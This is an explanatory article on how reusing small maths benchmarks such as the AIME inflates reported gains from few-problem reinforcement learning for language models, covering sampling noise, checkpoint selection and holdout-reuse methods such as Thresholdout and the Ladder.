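# Overfitting through evaluation reuse in small-sample reinforcement learning for language models

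## How few-problem reinforcement learning is trained and scored

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) trains a language model on problems whose answers a program can check. In maths, for example, the model writes a solution, the program compares the final number with the answer key, and training makes the model more likely to write solutions like those that reached the right answer. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its R1 reasoning models this way, and many research groups adopted the method after DeepSeek released the models in January 2025.

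Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) normally uses thousands of training problems. In 2025, several groups reported that a few problems, or even one, could be enough, and that a small model's average score on maths exams could double. Few-problem reinforcement learning is RLVR on a training set of one to about a thousand problems. The exams used in these reports are also small, some with only 30 questions, and researchers often use the same questions both to choose which version of the trained model to keep and to report its score. This evaluation reuse can inflate the score even when no one cheats. A researcher who keeps adjusting an experiment until the exam score rises may end up with a model that fits the quirks of those 30 questions (adaptive overfitting), and the gain will then shrink on other questions.

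### One training step

The usual algorithm is group relative policy optimization (GRPO). An older method, proximal policy optimization (PPO), needs a second model, the critic, to predict how much reward to expect. GRPO instead samples several answers to the same problem and compares them with each other (Raschka, *The State of Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning*).

Suppose the problem is to count the positive divisors of 360. (There are 24.) The model answers eight times. The answers differ because the model picks each token, a word or piece of a word, at random from a probability distribution; a setting called temperature controls how random. A program then pulls out the final number and gives a reward of 1 for 24 and 0 for anything else. Say two of the eight answers are right. The algorithm turns the rewards $r_i$ into advantages:

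$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \operatorname{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_8)}{\operatorname{std}(r_1,\dots,r_8)}$$

Here the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.43, so each right answer gets an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. The update then changes the model's parameters so as to make the right answers a little likelier and the wrong ones a little less likely. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example*, write the main term of the function that training minimises as

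$$-\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\min\big(\rho_i A_i,\ \operatorname{clip}(\rho_i,\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\,A_i\big)$$

where $G$ is the number of answers in the group and $\rho_i$ is the probability of answer $i$ under the model as it now stands, divided by its probability under the model that wrote it. The clipping is a brake. With $\varepsilon$ at 0.2, once a right answer has become 20% likelier there is nothing more to gain from pushing it further in that step. Two smaller terms penalise drift away from the starting model and encourage varied answers.

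Training gives the model a single bit of reward per answer, without showing it how to count divisors. Each step only shifts probability among answers that the model could already produce. A problem is useful only while the model sometimes solves it and sometimes fails, because if all eight answers are right or all eight are wrong, every reward equals the mean, every advantage is zero, and the main term has no effect.

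In an ordinary run, each step covers a batch of different problems, perhaps 128. To train on a single problem, Wang and colleagues copied it until it filled the batch. The model answered each of the 128 copies eight times, producing 1,024 answers to the same question per step, which the software processed in eight successive updates. A full run on their main model lasted 2,000 steps, or about two million attempts at one question. Training on one example therefore reduces the data required, but the computation is still on the scale of a normal run.

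### The exams

Six benchmarks recur in this literature. Wang and colleagues used all six, as did *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2025), which retested several published models under uniform conditions.

| Benchmark | Problems | Worth of one problem (points) | Standard error of a 30% score (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 30 | 3.3 | 8.4 |
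| AIME 2025 | 30 | 3.3 | 8.4 |
| AMC 2023 | 40 | 2.5 | 7.2 |
| Minerva Math | 272 | 0.4 | 2.8 |
| MATH-500 | 500 | 0.2 | 2.0 |
| OlympiadBench (English text-only part) | 675 | 0.15 | 1.8 |

The American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME) is a contest for strong American high-school students. It has two versions a year, each with 15 questions, and the median contestant solves between four and six. Every answer is an integer from 0 to 999, so a program can easily mark it, but a model may lose the mark by giving its answer in the wrong format, according to *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), which describes the MathArena testing platform. The AMC is the easier contest that feeds into the AIME. MATH-500 is a selection from a larger collection of competition problems, and Minerva Math contains undergraduate science questions from MIT.

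Papers often condense these results into one average, which hides how much the small benchmarks count. Wang and colleagues weight their six benchmarks equally, so the two AIMEs and the AMC make up half of the average despite holding only 100 of the 1,547 problems. Solving one more AIME problem raises the average by more than half a point, about as much as solving 17 more MATH-500 problems.

The models in this debate are mostly small research models from 2024 and 2025 that are cheap enough to train repeatedly, such as Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, Alibaba's 1.5-billion-parameter maths model, and Meta's Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. These exams are now too easy for leading models. In Vals AI's *AIME* (2026), a leaderboard that pools the 2024 and 2025 papers, the top score in April 2026 was 98.13% and twelve models scored above 95%. Vals AI has stopped running the test on new models because the scores have saturated.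 Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking* now lists both AIME 2025 and MATH-500 as legacy evaluations.

The newer, harder tests are often no larger than the ones they replaced, so the arithmetic of small exams still matters for frontier models. First Proof (2026), a project that sets research-level mathematics problems, used ten in October 2026. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved seven, and the best system, which ran on top of the same model, solved nine. The current Artificial Analysis index includes one set of 66 computer tasks and another of 40 physics problems.

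### What a score on 30 problems can tell

The basic score is pass@1, the share of problems that the model solves with one sampled answer. On a small exam this score varies from run to run, so researchers usually sample $k$ answers per problem and average the results, which gives avg@k. Wang and colleagues report avg@8 on the AIME and AMC. The *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) still follows this convention, giving its result on the 2026 AIME as pass@1 averaged over eight answers.

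Avg@k and pass@k are easy to confuse, but they can differ widely. *On the Opportunities and Challenges of Prefill-to-Autoregressive Cross-Model Transfer* (2026) defines avg@16 as the fraction of responses that are correct and pass@16 as the fraction of questions with at least one correct response. A model that solves every problem in exactly four of 16 tries has an avg@16 of 25% and a pass@16 of 100%.

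How far can chance move a pass@1 score? If a model's true accuracy is $p$ and the exam has $n$ problems, the standard error, meaning the typical distance between the measured score and the true one, is

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

For a score of 30%, the standard error is 8.4 percentage points on 30 problems and 2.0 on 500. As a rough rule, the true accuracy lies within two standard errors of the score, so nine right answers out of 30 are compatible with a true accuracy from about 13% to 47%.

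Averaging over more answers helps, but only with part of the error. Write $p_i$ for the model's chance of solving problem $i$. The squared standard error of an avg@k score is then

$$\frac{1}{n}\left(\operatorname{Var}(p_i) + \frac{\operatorname{mean}\big(p_i(1-p_i)\big)}{k}\right)$$

and $k$ appears only under the second term. Imagine a model with a 70% chance on ten of the problems, a 20% chance on another ten and no chance on the rest. Its expected score is 30%. With one answer per problem the standard error is 8.4 points, with eight it is 5.8, and with a million it would be 5.4. What remains is the luck of which 30 problems the examiners happened to set. Somebody who cares only about those 30 problems can ignore it. But a claim that training improved "mathematical reasoning" is a claim about other problems too.

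Published measurements of noise mostly cover the part that averaging removes. Hochlehnert and colleagues ran nine models with 20 sampling seeds each (a sampling seed fixes the random numbers used to generate the answers) and report standard deviations of 5 to 15 points. The upper figure cannot be a typical standard deviation on the AIME, since 30 independent right-or-wrong answers can produce at most 9.1 points. It is probably the gap between the best and worst runs. Their results for individual models are closer to what one would expect. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, for example, averaged 28.7% on AIME 2024 with a standard deviation of 4.8 points across ten seeds. Lambert, in *The Evolution of Frontier Model Evaluation*, gives a much lower noise figure of 0.54 points for AIME 2024 when each score averages 32 answers per problem. That figure indicates how closely a rerun would match the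 first run, but not how the same model would do on next year's exam.

Training is also random, because a different seed changes the answers the model samples as it learns and so produces a different finished model. Sampling more answers from one finished model cannot measure how much models vary between training runs.

### Where test scores get back into the experiment

A typical few-problem experiment goes through the stages below. A dagger marks each point where a researcher can look at the test score and use it to make a choice.

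> starting model → prompt † → training problem † → learning rate † → training run → stopping time † → checkpoint † → final score → publication †

Scoring a model starts with choosing the prompt, the temperature and the limit on answer length. Hochlehnert and colleagues found that temperature alone could move a score by up to 15 points. They recommend tuning it separately for each model, which is fair to the models. But they ran their own sweeps on AIME 2024, AMC 2023 and MATH-500, and tuning on a benchmark that will appear in the results is already a form of evaluation reuse.

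The next step is to choose what to train on. Any one problem matters little in a set of 1,000, but when a single problem is the whole dataset, the choice matters more, and it is practical to try a dozen candidates. If researchers keep the candidate with the highest test score, they have used the test set to select the training data. They may be tempted to choose the learning rate, which sets the size of each update, and every other number in the configuration file the same way.

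During a run, the software saves copies of the model, called checkpoints, at regular intervals. Wang and colleagues saved one every 20 steps, or 100 in a run of 2,000 steps, and by default they report the checkpoint with the best average on the six test benchmarks. They also stopped runs early if performance had already dropped significantly. Both practices are common and openly reported, but they let test results influence the experiment. The reported score is too high on average because it is the best of many noisy scores.

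The last choice is whether to publish the result. Ten groups may each try a trick that does nothing, and only the group whose score rose six points by chance publishes. This selection can occur even if all ten groups handled their test data properly, and readers can't detect it from the published paper.

None of this is specific to few-problem training. In a course on the subject, Lambert tells students that every training decision, from the data mix to the choice of which checkpoint to release, rests on benchmark scores, and that laboratories do not disclose which public benchmarks they held out and which they optimised against. The standard safeguard is to make these decisions using a validation set, a separate collection of problems, and to use a fresh test set only once the decisions are final. With exams of 30 questions, though, splitting off a validation set leaves even fewer questions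 for the test, so people skip it.

### Five reasons for a higher score

When a paper reports that a model rose from 30% to 40%, five things may have contributed, in any mixture.

| Source | Example | Does the gain persist on a fresh exam? |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling noise | The same model solves 9 of 30 problems on Monday and 12 on Tuesday. | No |
| Selection on the test set | A researcher scores 100 checkpoints on the AIME and reports the best. | No, apart from any real gain underneath |
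| Contamination | The model's training data included the exam and its answers. | No |
| A low baseline | The starting model solved problems but lost marks for its answer format, and training fixed the format. | Yes |
| Real improvement | The trained model solves problems that the starting model fails even with a good prompt. | Yes |

Contamination sometimes shows up as unusually short correct answers. *The Price of Thinking* (2026) describes a model from Anthropic's Claude Sonnet line that answered two AIME 2025 problems correctly in about ten tokens each, too few for any hidden working. It used 755 and 1,627 tokens on the problems at the same positions in AIME 2026, though the comparison is only suggestive because the problems are different.

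Testing on a new exam can expose other false gains, but not those that come from a low baseline, because a model that has learned to put its answer in the right place will do so on the new exam too. Measuring the starting model again under better conditions reveals the problem, and its score can change a lot. On MATH-500, Wang and colleagues report a score of 36.0% for Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B before any training, while Hochlehnert and colleagues report 51.7%. The gap is almost 16 points, and the standard error on this exam is about two points.

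Whether fixing such a fault counts as improvement depends partly on how improvement is defined. Researchers call it elicitation when training gets a model to show an ability it already had. Elicitation is useful to someone who wants correct answers in the right format, but it is weak evidence that the model has learned any mathematics, and a better prompt might have raised the score by the same amount without training.

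## Why a reused test set misleads: the reusable holdout and the Ladder

### The best of twenty equal checkpoints

Suppose a training run produces 20 equally good checkpoints, each with a long-run solve rate of 30% on AIME-style problems. A researcher scores all 20 on the same 30 problems, with one answer per problem, and reports the best score. If every checkpoint has a 30% chance of solving each problem, the best score will average about 45.6%. That is 15.6 points too high, even though each of the 20 scores, taken alone, was an unbiased estimate.

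To see where the excess comes from, split the score of checkpoint $j$ into three parts:

$$\text{score}_j = \mu_j + d_j + e_j$$

Here $\mu_j$ is the checkpoint's true accuracy on problems of this kind. The deviation $d_j$ is how much higher or lower its accuracy on these 30 problems would be than $\mu_j$, if averaged over infinitely many sampled answers. The term $e_j$ is decoding noise, the random variation from which answers the model happened to sample. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) makes the same split by treating an exam's questions as a random draw from an unseen population.

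In the example every problem is equally hard, so $d_j$ is zero and decoding noise causes the entire excess. The noise has a standard deviation of 8.4 points, and the largest of 20 independent draws from a normal distribution lies on average 1.87 standard deviations above the mean, which gives the excess of 15.6 points. Sampling eight answers per problem divides the standard deviation by $\sqrt{8}$ and reduces the excess to 5.5 points.

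| Equal checkpoints compared | Excess of the best, 1 answer per problem | 8 answers | 64 answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 9.7 | 3.4 | 1.2 |
| 20 | 15.6 | 5.5 | 2.0 |
| 100 | 21.0 | 7.4 | 2.6 |

Real checkpoints show a smaller excess, partly because real exams mix easy and hard problems, and a problem that every checkpoint always fails adds no noise. On the earlier mixed exam, where the model's chances were 70%, 20% and zero, decoding noise has a standard deviation of 6.4 points instead of 8.4. Averaging can't remove the deviation, which has a standard deviation of 5.4 points, but neighbouring checkpoints share most of it because they are nearly the same model and are strong and weak on the same problems. A shared deviation raises or lowers all 20 scores together, so it doesn't help any one checkpoint win. If the checkpoints share it completely, the best of 20 scores is on average 12.0 points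 too high with one answer per problem and 4.2 with eight. If each checkpoint had an independent deviation, the figures would be 15.6 and 10.9. Real checkpoints also differ in true accuracy. When one is far better than the rest, it tends to win because of its accuracy, and luck then inflates its score less.

*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) used 500 software tasks from the SWE-bench Verified benchmark to compare two training runs that started from the same checkpoint. In the difference between the two runs, the uncertainty due to the choice of questions was only about a sixth of the uncertainty due to decoding. For differences between finished models on MATH-500, the ratio was typically less than half. Both kinds of uncertainty shrink with the square root of the number of questions, so the ratios should be similar on a shorter exam of the same type.

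A researcher who picks a checkpoint by its score can correct for decoding noise with relatively little compute by sampling fresh answers from the chosen checkpoint and reporting their average score. The fresh answers played no part in the choice, so their noise is as likely to lower the score as to raise it.

Sampling new answers to the same problems doesn't reduce the deviation. If the exam happens to contain four counting problems and one checkpoint is unusually good at counting, its lead will survive a million answers per problem but disappear on an exam with fewer counting problems. Only new problems can expose this. Wang points out that a plot of test score against training step can't, because every point uses the same problems. Wang accepts a gap between two such curves as good evidence only where decoding noise is larger than the variation due to the choice of problems, as it was in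 the two runs above.

Miller advises against removing decoding noise by setting the temperature to zero, which makes the model always pick its most likely token. Miller's example is a set of true-or-false questions on which the model's chance of a correct answer is spread evenly between 0 and 1. At the normal temperature, the variance of a question's score is 1/4, of which 1/12 comes from differences between questions and 1/6 from decoding. At temperature zero, any chance above one half becomes 1 and any chance below it becomes 0. This removes the decoding variance but triples the variance between questions to 1/4, so the total is unchanged and only new questions can now reduce it.

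### Models fixed before the exam

Expected excess is one way to measure the damage. A stricter question is how far off *any* of $k$ scores could be, with 95% confidence. Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, start from a standard answer that combines two facts. By Hoeffding's inequality, the score of a single model on $n$ independently drawn problems misses its true accuracy by more than $\varepsilon$ with probability at most $2e^{-2\varepsilon^2 n}$. And the chance that at least one of $k$ unlucky events happens is no more than the sum of their separate chances, which is called the union bound. Together:

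$$\Pr\big[\text{some score is off by more than } \varepsilon\big] \le 2k\,e^{-2\varepsilon^2 n}$$

Setting the right-hand side to 5% and solving gives a margin of $\varepsilon=\sqrt{\ln(40k)/(2n)}$.

| Models scored | Margin with 30 problems (points) | 500 problems | 10,000 problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25 | 6 | 1.4 |
| 100 | 37 | 9 | 2.0 |
| 10,000 | 46 | 11 | 2.5 |

These margins are cautious because they assume an accuracy of 50%, where the noise is greatest, and ignore the correlation between models. They depend on the number of models only through a logarithm, so scoring 10,000 models instead of 100 widens them by about a quarter. Testing many models therefore adds little error, provided the models were chosen without using results from the same test set.

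The inequality requires that the $k$ models not depend on the exam. The 100 checkpoints of a single run meet this condition as long as no test score influenced the run. The researcher may pick the winner afterwards, because the inequality covers all 100 at once, including whichever one wins. But if the researcher looks at the scores, raises the learning rate and trains again, the new model depends on the exam, because a different set of 30 problems would have produced different scores, a different learning rate and a different model. Hoeffding's inequality applies to a fixed model and a randomly drawn exam, so it gives no guarantee for the new model.

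In the theory of adaptive data analysis, a request for a score is a query, and queries are adaptive when later ones depend on earlier answers. *Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) started the formal study of how many adaptive queries a dataset can support. The number of examples needed to answer queries accurately grows with the logarithm of the number of queries when they are fixed in advance, but in the worst case it grows in proportion to that number when they are adaptive and answered with plain averages, the usual way to report benchmark scores.

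### Combining random answer sheets

An attack on leaderboards by Blum and Hardt shows how this can happen. Imagine a test of $n$ true-or-false questions whose answers are secret, and an attacker who never reads the questions. The attacker

1. fills in $k$ answer sheets by tossing a coin,
2. submits them all and sees their scores,
3. throws away every sheet that scored below half, and
4. builds a final sheet by majority vote among the rest, question by question.

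A random sheet gets half the questions right, give or take about $\sqrt{n}/2$. The sheets that beat one half do so by about $0.4\sqrt{n}$ questions on average. With 4,000 questions, a surviving sheet is right on any given question with a probability of about 50.6%. That advantage is negligible for a single sheet, but the sheets' errors are nearly independent, so a majority vote adds up their small advantages. The vote scores about 57% when it starts from 400 random sheets and about 71% when it starts from 4,000 sheets. In general, the advantage over one half grows like $\sqrt{k/n}$, so keeping it small requires $n$ to grow in proportion to $k$.

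The final sheet has no predictive skill. Blum and Hardt ran the attack on 12,000 random labels, of which the leaderboard used 4,000. On the other 8,000, the final sheet's accuracy stayed close to 50%, while a leaderboard of the kind used by the competition platform Kaggle reported a strongly inflated result. The attack is barely adaptive, because the attacker fixes all the random sheets beforehand and only the last submission depends on any score.

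This attack does not carry over directly to a maths exam. A random guess at an AIME answer is right one time in a thousand, so nearly every random answer sheet would score zero and reveal nothing. The analysis in *The advantages of multiple classes for reducing overfitting from test set reuse* (2019) supports this intuition for an attacker with no prior idea of the answers. The paper also tests ways to narrow the options with a good baseline classifier. A language model narrows them a great deal, because its answers to a hard problem may be split between two or three numbers. *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?* (Allouah and Duchi, 2026) adapts the attack to language-model benchmarks by sending each question at random to one of two models, then taking a majority vote among the routing rules.

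Many researchers in few-problem reinforcement learning try 40 small changes to a training recipe, keep the ones that raised the test score, and combine them. If none of the changes does anything, this is much the same procedure as the coin-tossing attack, and each kept change fits the test set slightly by chance. How much the combined changes inflate the score depends on how they interact inside the model, which the theory can't predict.

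### Thresholdout

*Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) shows how an analyst can overfit to a holdout set through what looks like ordinary data analysis. The experiment uses 20,000 examples, each with 10,000 attributes of pure noise and a random label of +1 or −1, so no classifier can truly beat 50% accuracy. An imaginary analyst splits the examples into a training set and a holdout set of 10,000 each. The analyst keeps the attributes whose correlation with the label has the same sign on both sets and a magnitude of at least one standard deviation on each. The 500 of these with the strongest training correlation then vote on the label. The resulting classifier scores over 63% on both the training set and the holdout set.

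A short calculation reproduces the 63% figure. A worthless attribute has about a 5% chance of passing the check, so about 500 of the 10,000 pass. On the holdout set, each of these has a chance correlation with the label of about 0.015. Together they produce a signal of $500 \times 0.015 \approx 7.6$ against noise of $\sqrt{500} \approx 22.4$. A normal variable with that ratio of mean to standard deviation is positive 63% of the time. The signal appears because the analyst used the same holdout set both to choose the attributes and to grade the result.

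Cross-validation and the bootstrap, two standard ways of reusing data, would not have helped, because the analyst would still have chosen the attributes using the same data that was used to evaluate them. Dwork and colleagues instead propose Thresholdout, an algorithm that answers the analyst's queries without giving direct access to the holdout set. It has a threshold $T$, a noise level and a budget $B$, and it handles each query as follows.

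1. The analyst submits a function to average, such as "does this classifier get the example right?"
2. Thresholdout computes the average on the training set and on the holdout set.
3. It compares the gap between them with $T$ plus some random noise.
4. If the gap is smaller, it returns the *training* average. The analyst learns only that the two roughly agree.
5. If the gap is larger, it returns the holdout average with noise added, and the budget falls by one.
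6. When the budget reaches zero, it stops answering.

With a threshold of four points, the reusable holdout would normally return 63% for a classifier that scores 63% on the training set and 61% on the holdout set. If the holdout score were 50% instead, it would return roughly 50% and use one unit of budget. In the experiment on pure noise, this stopped the analyst from overfitting the holdout set, although the reported accuracies could still be off by up to four points. In a companion experiment where 20 of the attributes carried a weak real signal, the analyst still found a good classifier.

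The algorithm charges only for mistakes. A query whose training average was about right costs almost nothing, and the number of such queries can grow exponentially with the size of the holdout set. The budget limits how many times the analyst may bring an overfitted idea. Dwork and colleagues prove that every answer is accurate to within $\tau$, until the budget runs out, if the size of the holdout set is of order

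$$\frac{\ln(m/\beta)}{\tau^2}\cdot\min\Big(B,\ \sqrt{B\,\ln(\ln(m/\beta)/\tau)}\Big)$$

where $m$ is the number of queries and $\beta$ the permitted chance of failure. The first factor is roughly the price of $m$ queries fixed in advance, and the second is the surcharge for overfitting. In their own experiment they used less noise than the proof requires, so the good result there is evidence that the method works and not an instance of the theorem.

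Few-problem training doesn't fit this setup very well. After 2,000 steps on one problem, the model's training score is close to 100% and can't be used to estimate its score on an exam. Thresholdout would need a different first guess, for instance the score on a separate validation set. The theorem permits this, but the validation set requires extra problems.

### Why noise and short answers protect a test set

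The proof for Thresholdout relies on differential privacy, a concept invented to protect people whose records are in a database. An algorithm $\mathcal{A}$ is $\varepsilon$-differentially private if replacing any single record can raise the probability of any set of outputs by a factor of at most $e^{\varepsilon}$:

$$\Pr[\mathcal{A}(S)\in O]\ \le\ e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[\mathcal{A}(S')\in O]$$

for all datasets $S$ and $S'$ that differ in one record. For a test set, the records are the problems. If the answers hardly depend on any one problem, they reveal little about the accidents of the exam, and a researcher can't fit accidents that the answers don't reveal. Two properties make the argument work for a long project. Whatever a researcher computes or decides from private answers is itself private, however strange the researcher's reasoning. And privacy losses add up in a controlled way, so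 a hundred slightly leaky answers have a known total leak. Dwork and colleagues conclude that a researcher who sees the data only through such answers can be treated almost as if the data had arrived after all the decisions.

Privacy requires noise, and smaller test sets need more of it. Changing one problem out of 30 can move the average score by 3.3 points. To hide that change with $\varepsilon = 0.1$, roughly the level that the theory links to 10-point accuracy, the algorithm must add noise with a typical size of 33 points to a single reported average. With 10,000 problems, the typical noise would be a tenth of a point.

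Another protection is to keep the feedback from the exam short. If the feedback so far could have turned out in only $N$ different ways, a researcher who follows a fixed method could have arrived at only $N$ different models, and the union bound applies with $N$ in place of $k$. Dwork and colleagues call this the description-length argument. Ordinary scores make $N$ large. An exam with 30 problems has 31 possible scores, so ten submissions have $31^{10}$ possible histories. The union bound depends on the logarithm of that number, which grows in proportion to the number of submissions, so the bound loses its advantage.

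In *The Generic Holdout*, Nakkiran and Błasiok (2018) propose releasing only "pass" or "fail" for each idea and stopping after one or a few passes. If a researcher stops at the first pass, every earlier idea must have failed. The researcher could therefore, in principle, have written the whole list of ideas in advance by assuming that each one would fail. Because the list doesn't depend on the test set, the margins for models fixed in advance apply to it, and the number of failed ideas can grow exponentially with the number of examples. The drawback is that the researcher never learns how close a failed idea came to passing. Getting an accurate score for the idea that passed also requires another set of problems.

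### The Ladder

Competitions can't stop at the first success, since entrants want to see where they stand. Blum and Hardt therefore ask for less than Dwork and colleagues do. They require only that the published *best score so far* be close to the true accuracy of the best submission so far, not that every submission get an accurate score. Their algorithm, the Ladder, compares each new submission's score with the published best. If the new score is higher by more than a fixed step $\eta$, the Ladder publishes it, rounded to a multiple of $\eta$. Otherwise it repeats the old best score, and the entrant learns only that there was no clear improvement.

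The proof is a description-length argument. With a step of ten points the published score can improve at most about ten times, however many submissions arrive. To write down the whole history, it is enough to note when the improvements happened and what the new scores were. There are few such histories compared with those of an ordinary leaderboard, so the union bound remains useful. With a suitable step, the error after $k$ submissions is of order

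$$\left(\frac{\log(kn)}{n}\right)^{1/3}$$

The majority-vote attack causes an error of at least order $\sqrt{k/n}$ on an ordinary leaderboard. The Ladder's error bound replaces $k$ with its logarithm, but has a cube root instead of a square root. Blum and Hardt also prove that no method can do better than $\sqrt{\log(k)/n}$, even for models fixed in advance.

The step is hard to choose, so Blum and Hardt give a second version with no parameter to set. It publishes a new score only if the improvement exceeds $s/\sqrt{n}$, where $s$ is the standard deviation of the problem-by-problem differences between the new submission and the previous best. On 30 problems, suppose a new checkpoint solves five problems that the old best failed and fails three that it solved. The gain is 6.7 points and the required improvement is 9.5, so the old score stays. If it gains six and loses two, the improvement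 is 13.3 points against a requirement of 9.3, so the new score is published. The test is lenient, corresponding to a significance level of about 15%. Blum and Hardt describe it as a heuristic, because a significance level loses its usual meaning when earlier scores have influenced the submission.

The lenient version of the Ladder still resisted the majority-vote attack on 4,000 labels, even when the attack was adapted to it. Each record makes the next one harder to reach by luck, so $k$ random answer sheets set only about $\log k$ records, and the attacker has only that many useful sheets to combine. In a replay of 1,785 real submissions to a Kaggle contest on predicting photo quality, the Ladder produced almost the same ranking as Kaggle's own system, with a few swaps among the top ten that were not statistically significant. The protection therefore did little harm to honest entrants,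 though that contest also had little overfitting to prevent.

Blum and Hardt suggest that the Ladder may explain why reused test sets often cause less trouble than feared. Researchers are in effect running the algorithm by hand if they react only to results well above the previous best, rather than keeping whichever of 100 checkpoints has the highest average by any margin. Allouah and Duchi show that the Ladder's protection against overfitting can also weaken when a leaderboard ranks models by several criteria at once.

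### The price of answering every question

The Ladder avoids a limit on methods that must accurately answer every adaptive query. Hardt and Ullman (2014), in *Preventing False Discovery in Interactive Data Analysis is Hard*, proved that no computationally efficient algorithm with $n$ examples can accurately answer much more than $n^3$ adaptive queries, assuming that one-way functions, a basic ingredient of modern cryptography, exist. If the queries are fixed in advance, plain averages over the examples can accurately answer exponentially many.

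Their proof describes a hostile analyst who works out which examples the algorithm holds. It uses a method for catching film pirates, in which a distributor puts different hidden marks in each customer's copy so that even a pirated version mixed from several copies reveals at least one of the customers who supplied them. In the proof, the algorithm's answers correspond to the pirated version, and the examples it holds correspond to those customers. About $n^2$ queries expose one example. The analyst then designs new queries that leave it out and repeats the process. After almost $n$ rounds, the algorithm has practically no unexposed data left, and the analyst can easily find a query that it gets badly wrong.

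Steinke and Ullman (2014), in *Interactive Fingerprinting Codes and the Hardness of Preventing False Discovery*, found a code that exposes nearly all the examples with about $n^2$ queries. Dwork and colleagues had already shown that adding independent noise to each answer is enough to handle about $n^2$ queries, so the two bounds match up to minor factors. Answering $k$ adaptive queries therefore requires a dataset whose size grows like $\sqrt{k}$. Bassily, Nissim and colleagues (2015), in *Algorithmic Stability for Adaptive Data Analysis*, later sharpened the upper bounds and extended them to more general kinds of query.

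At these rates, raising the number of queries from 100 to 10,000 requires about one and a half times as many problems for the same margin if all the queries are fixed in advance. With adaptive queries, the requirement grows about tenfold with well-chosen noise and can grow a hundredfold with plain averages. Plugging $n = 30$ into the formula does not show that a 30-problem exam is good for 900 queries, because the theorems describe how the requirement grows and leave out large constants.

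### What the guarantees are worth at 30 problems

The theorems are correct, but their guarantees are almost useless on a test set of 30 problems. For 100 submissions, the smallest margin of error they guarantee is 37 points, and for the most sophisticated methods the margin exceeds 100 points, the full range of possible scores. A rise from 30% to 40% is well within even the smallest of these margins.

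The table gives the margin, in points, that each method guarantees with 95% confidence over 100 submissions. The Ladder's row uses the published theorem with the step size that gives the smallest margin, and its guarantee applies only to the best score so far. Thresholdout's row assumes a budget of one overfitted query.

| Method | 30 problems | 500 problems | 10,000 problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| All models fixed before the exam | 37 | 9 | 2 |
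| Only "pass" or "fail", stopping at the first pass | 37 | 9 | 2 |
| A separate slice of the exam for each submission | impossible | 91 | 20 |
| The Ladder | over 100 | over 40 | over 15 |
| Thresholdout | over 100 | over 100 | over 100 |

With the constants in its proof, Thresholdout would need about 1.4 million holdout problems to guarantee estimates accurate to within 10 points here. Dwork and colleagues did not intend those constants for direct use, and the algorithm works with far less data in their experiment. But even with practical settings, it would give little protection against overfitting with only 30 problems. A threshold of four points is half the standard error of a single score, so chance differences would often exceed it and use up the budget.

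In *Guaranteed Validity for Empirical Approaches to Adaptive Data Analysis*, Rogers, Srebro and colleagues (2019) reached a similar conclusion about much larger datasets. They tightened the worst-case bounds as far as they could, but the bounds still often failed to beat the crude method of using fresh data for every query. The bounds do better only when both the dataset and the number of queries are large. They are weak partly because they must hold even for an analyst who is trying to overfit. The paper's alternative, Guess and Check, lets the researcher use any method to guess a score and an error margin from one part of the data, then checks the guess on the other part. Each wrong guess widens the margins for later guesses, while correct guesses have little effect. This improves on the worst-case bounds by orders of magnitude, but it requires splitting the data in two, which would leave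 only 15 problems in each half of a 30-problem exam.

With 30 problems, the guaranteed margin of error is already 25 points for a single model scored once. Limiting access to the test set can't make it more informative than it was on first use. The pass-or-fail method does best because its margin is no wider than the one for testing 100 fixed models, but that margin is 37 points. A researcher with 30 problems therefore needs more problems. A test set of 10,000 can tolerate a good deal of careless reuse.

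A guarantee of 37 points covers the worst case, so typical scores can be off by less. The 20 equal checkpoints at the start gave an average excess of 12 to 16 points with one answer per problem and 4 to 11 with eight, depending on the mix of problems and how much the checkpoints had in common. *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (2026) notes that heavily reused benchmarks in machine learning have often stayed useful for longer than worst-case theory suggests, and *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set* (2026) tests this more severely by giving a tuning procedure direct access to the test set. Most of the reassuring evidence comes from image recognition and Kaggle contests, where test sets usually have thousands of examples.

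## Training on a single example: the 1-shot result of 2025

In April 2025, Wang and colleagues reported that reinforcement learning on one maths problem, which they called 1-shot RLVR, doubled a small model's average score on six benchmarks. Their main model, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, rose from 36.0% to 73.6% on MATH-500 and from 17.6% to 35.7% on the six-benchmark average. When they trained the same model on 1,209 problems, it reached 73.6% and 35.9%.

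Training on one problem seems to produce a large gain and to work as well as training on a thousand, but the first claim is much easier to defend than the second.

### Finding the problem

Wang and colleagues drew the 1,209 problems at random from DeepScaleR, a public collection of about 40,000 competition problems. To find promising ones, they trained the model on all 1,209 for 500 steps, which at 128 problems per step comes to about 53 passes through the set. For each problem $i$ they recorded the model's success rate in every pass, $s_{i,1},\dots,s_{i,E}$, and ranked the problems by a *historical variance score*:

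$$v_i = \operatorname{Var}(s_{i,1},\dots,s_{i,E})$$

A problem that the model always solves, or never solves, scores zero. If the model fails a problem throughout the first half of training and solves it throughout the second half, the score is 0.25, the maximum. GRPO learns only from differences in reward, so problems whose success rate changes should be more useful. The ranking uses no test scores, but it requires a training run on the whole pool, so finding a problem this way still takes the large dataset.

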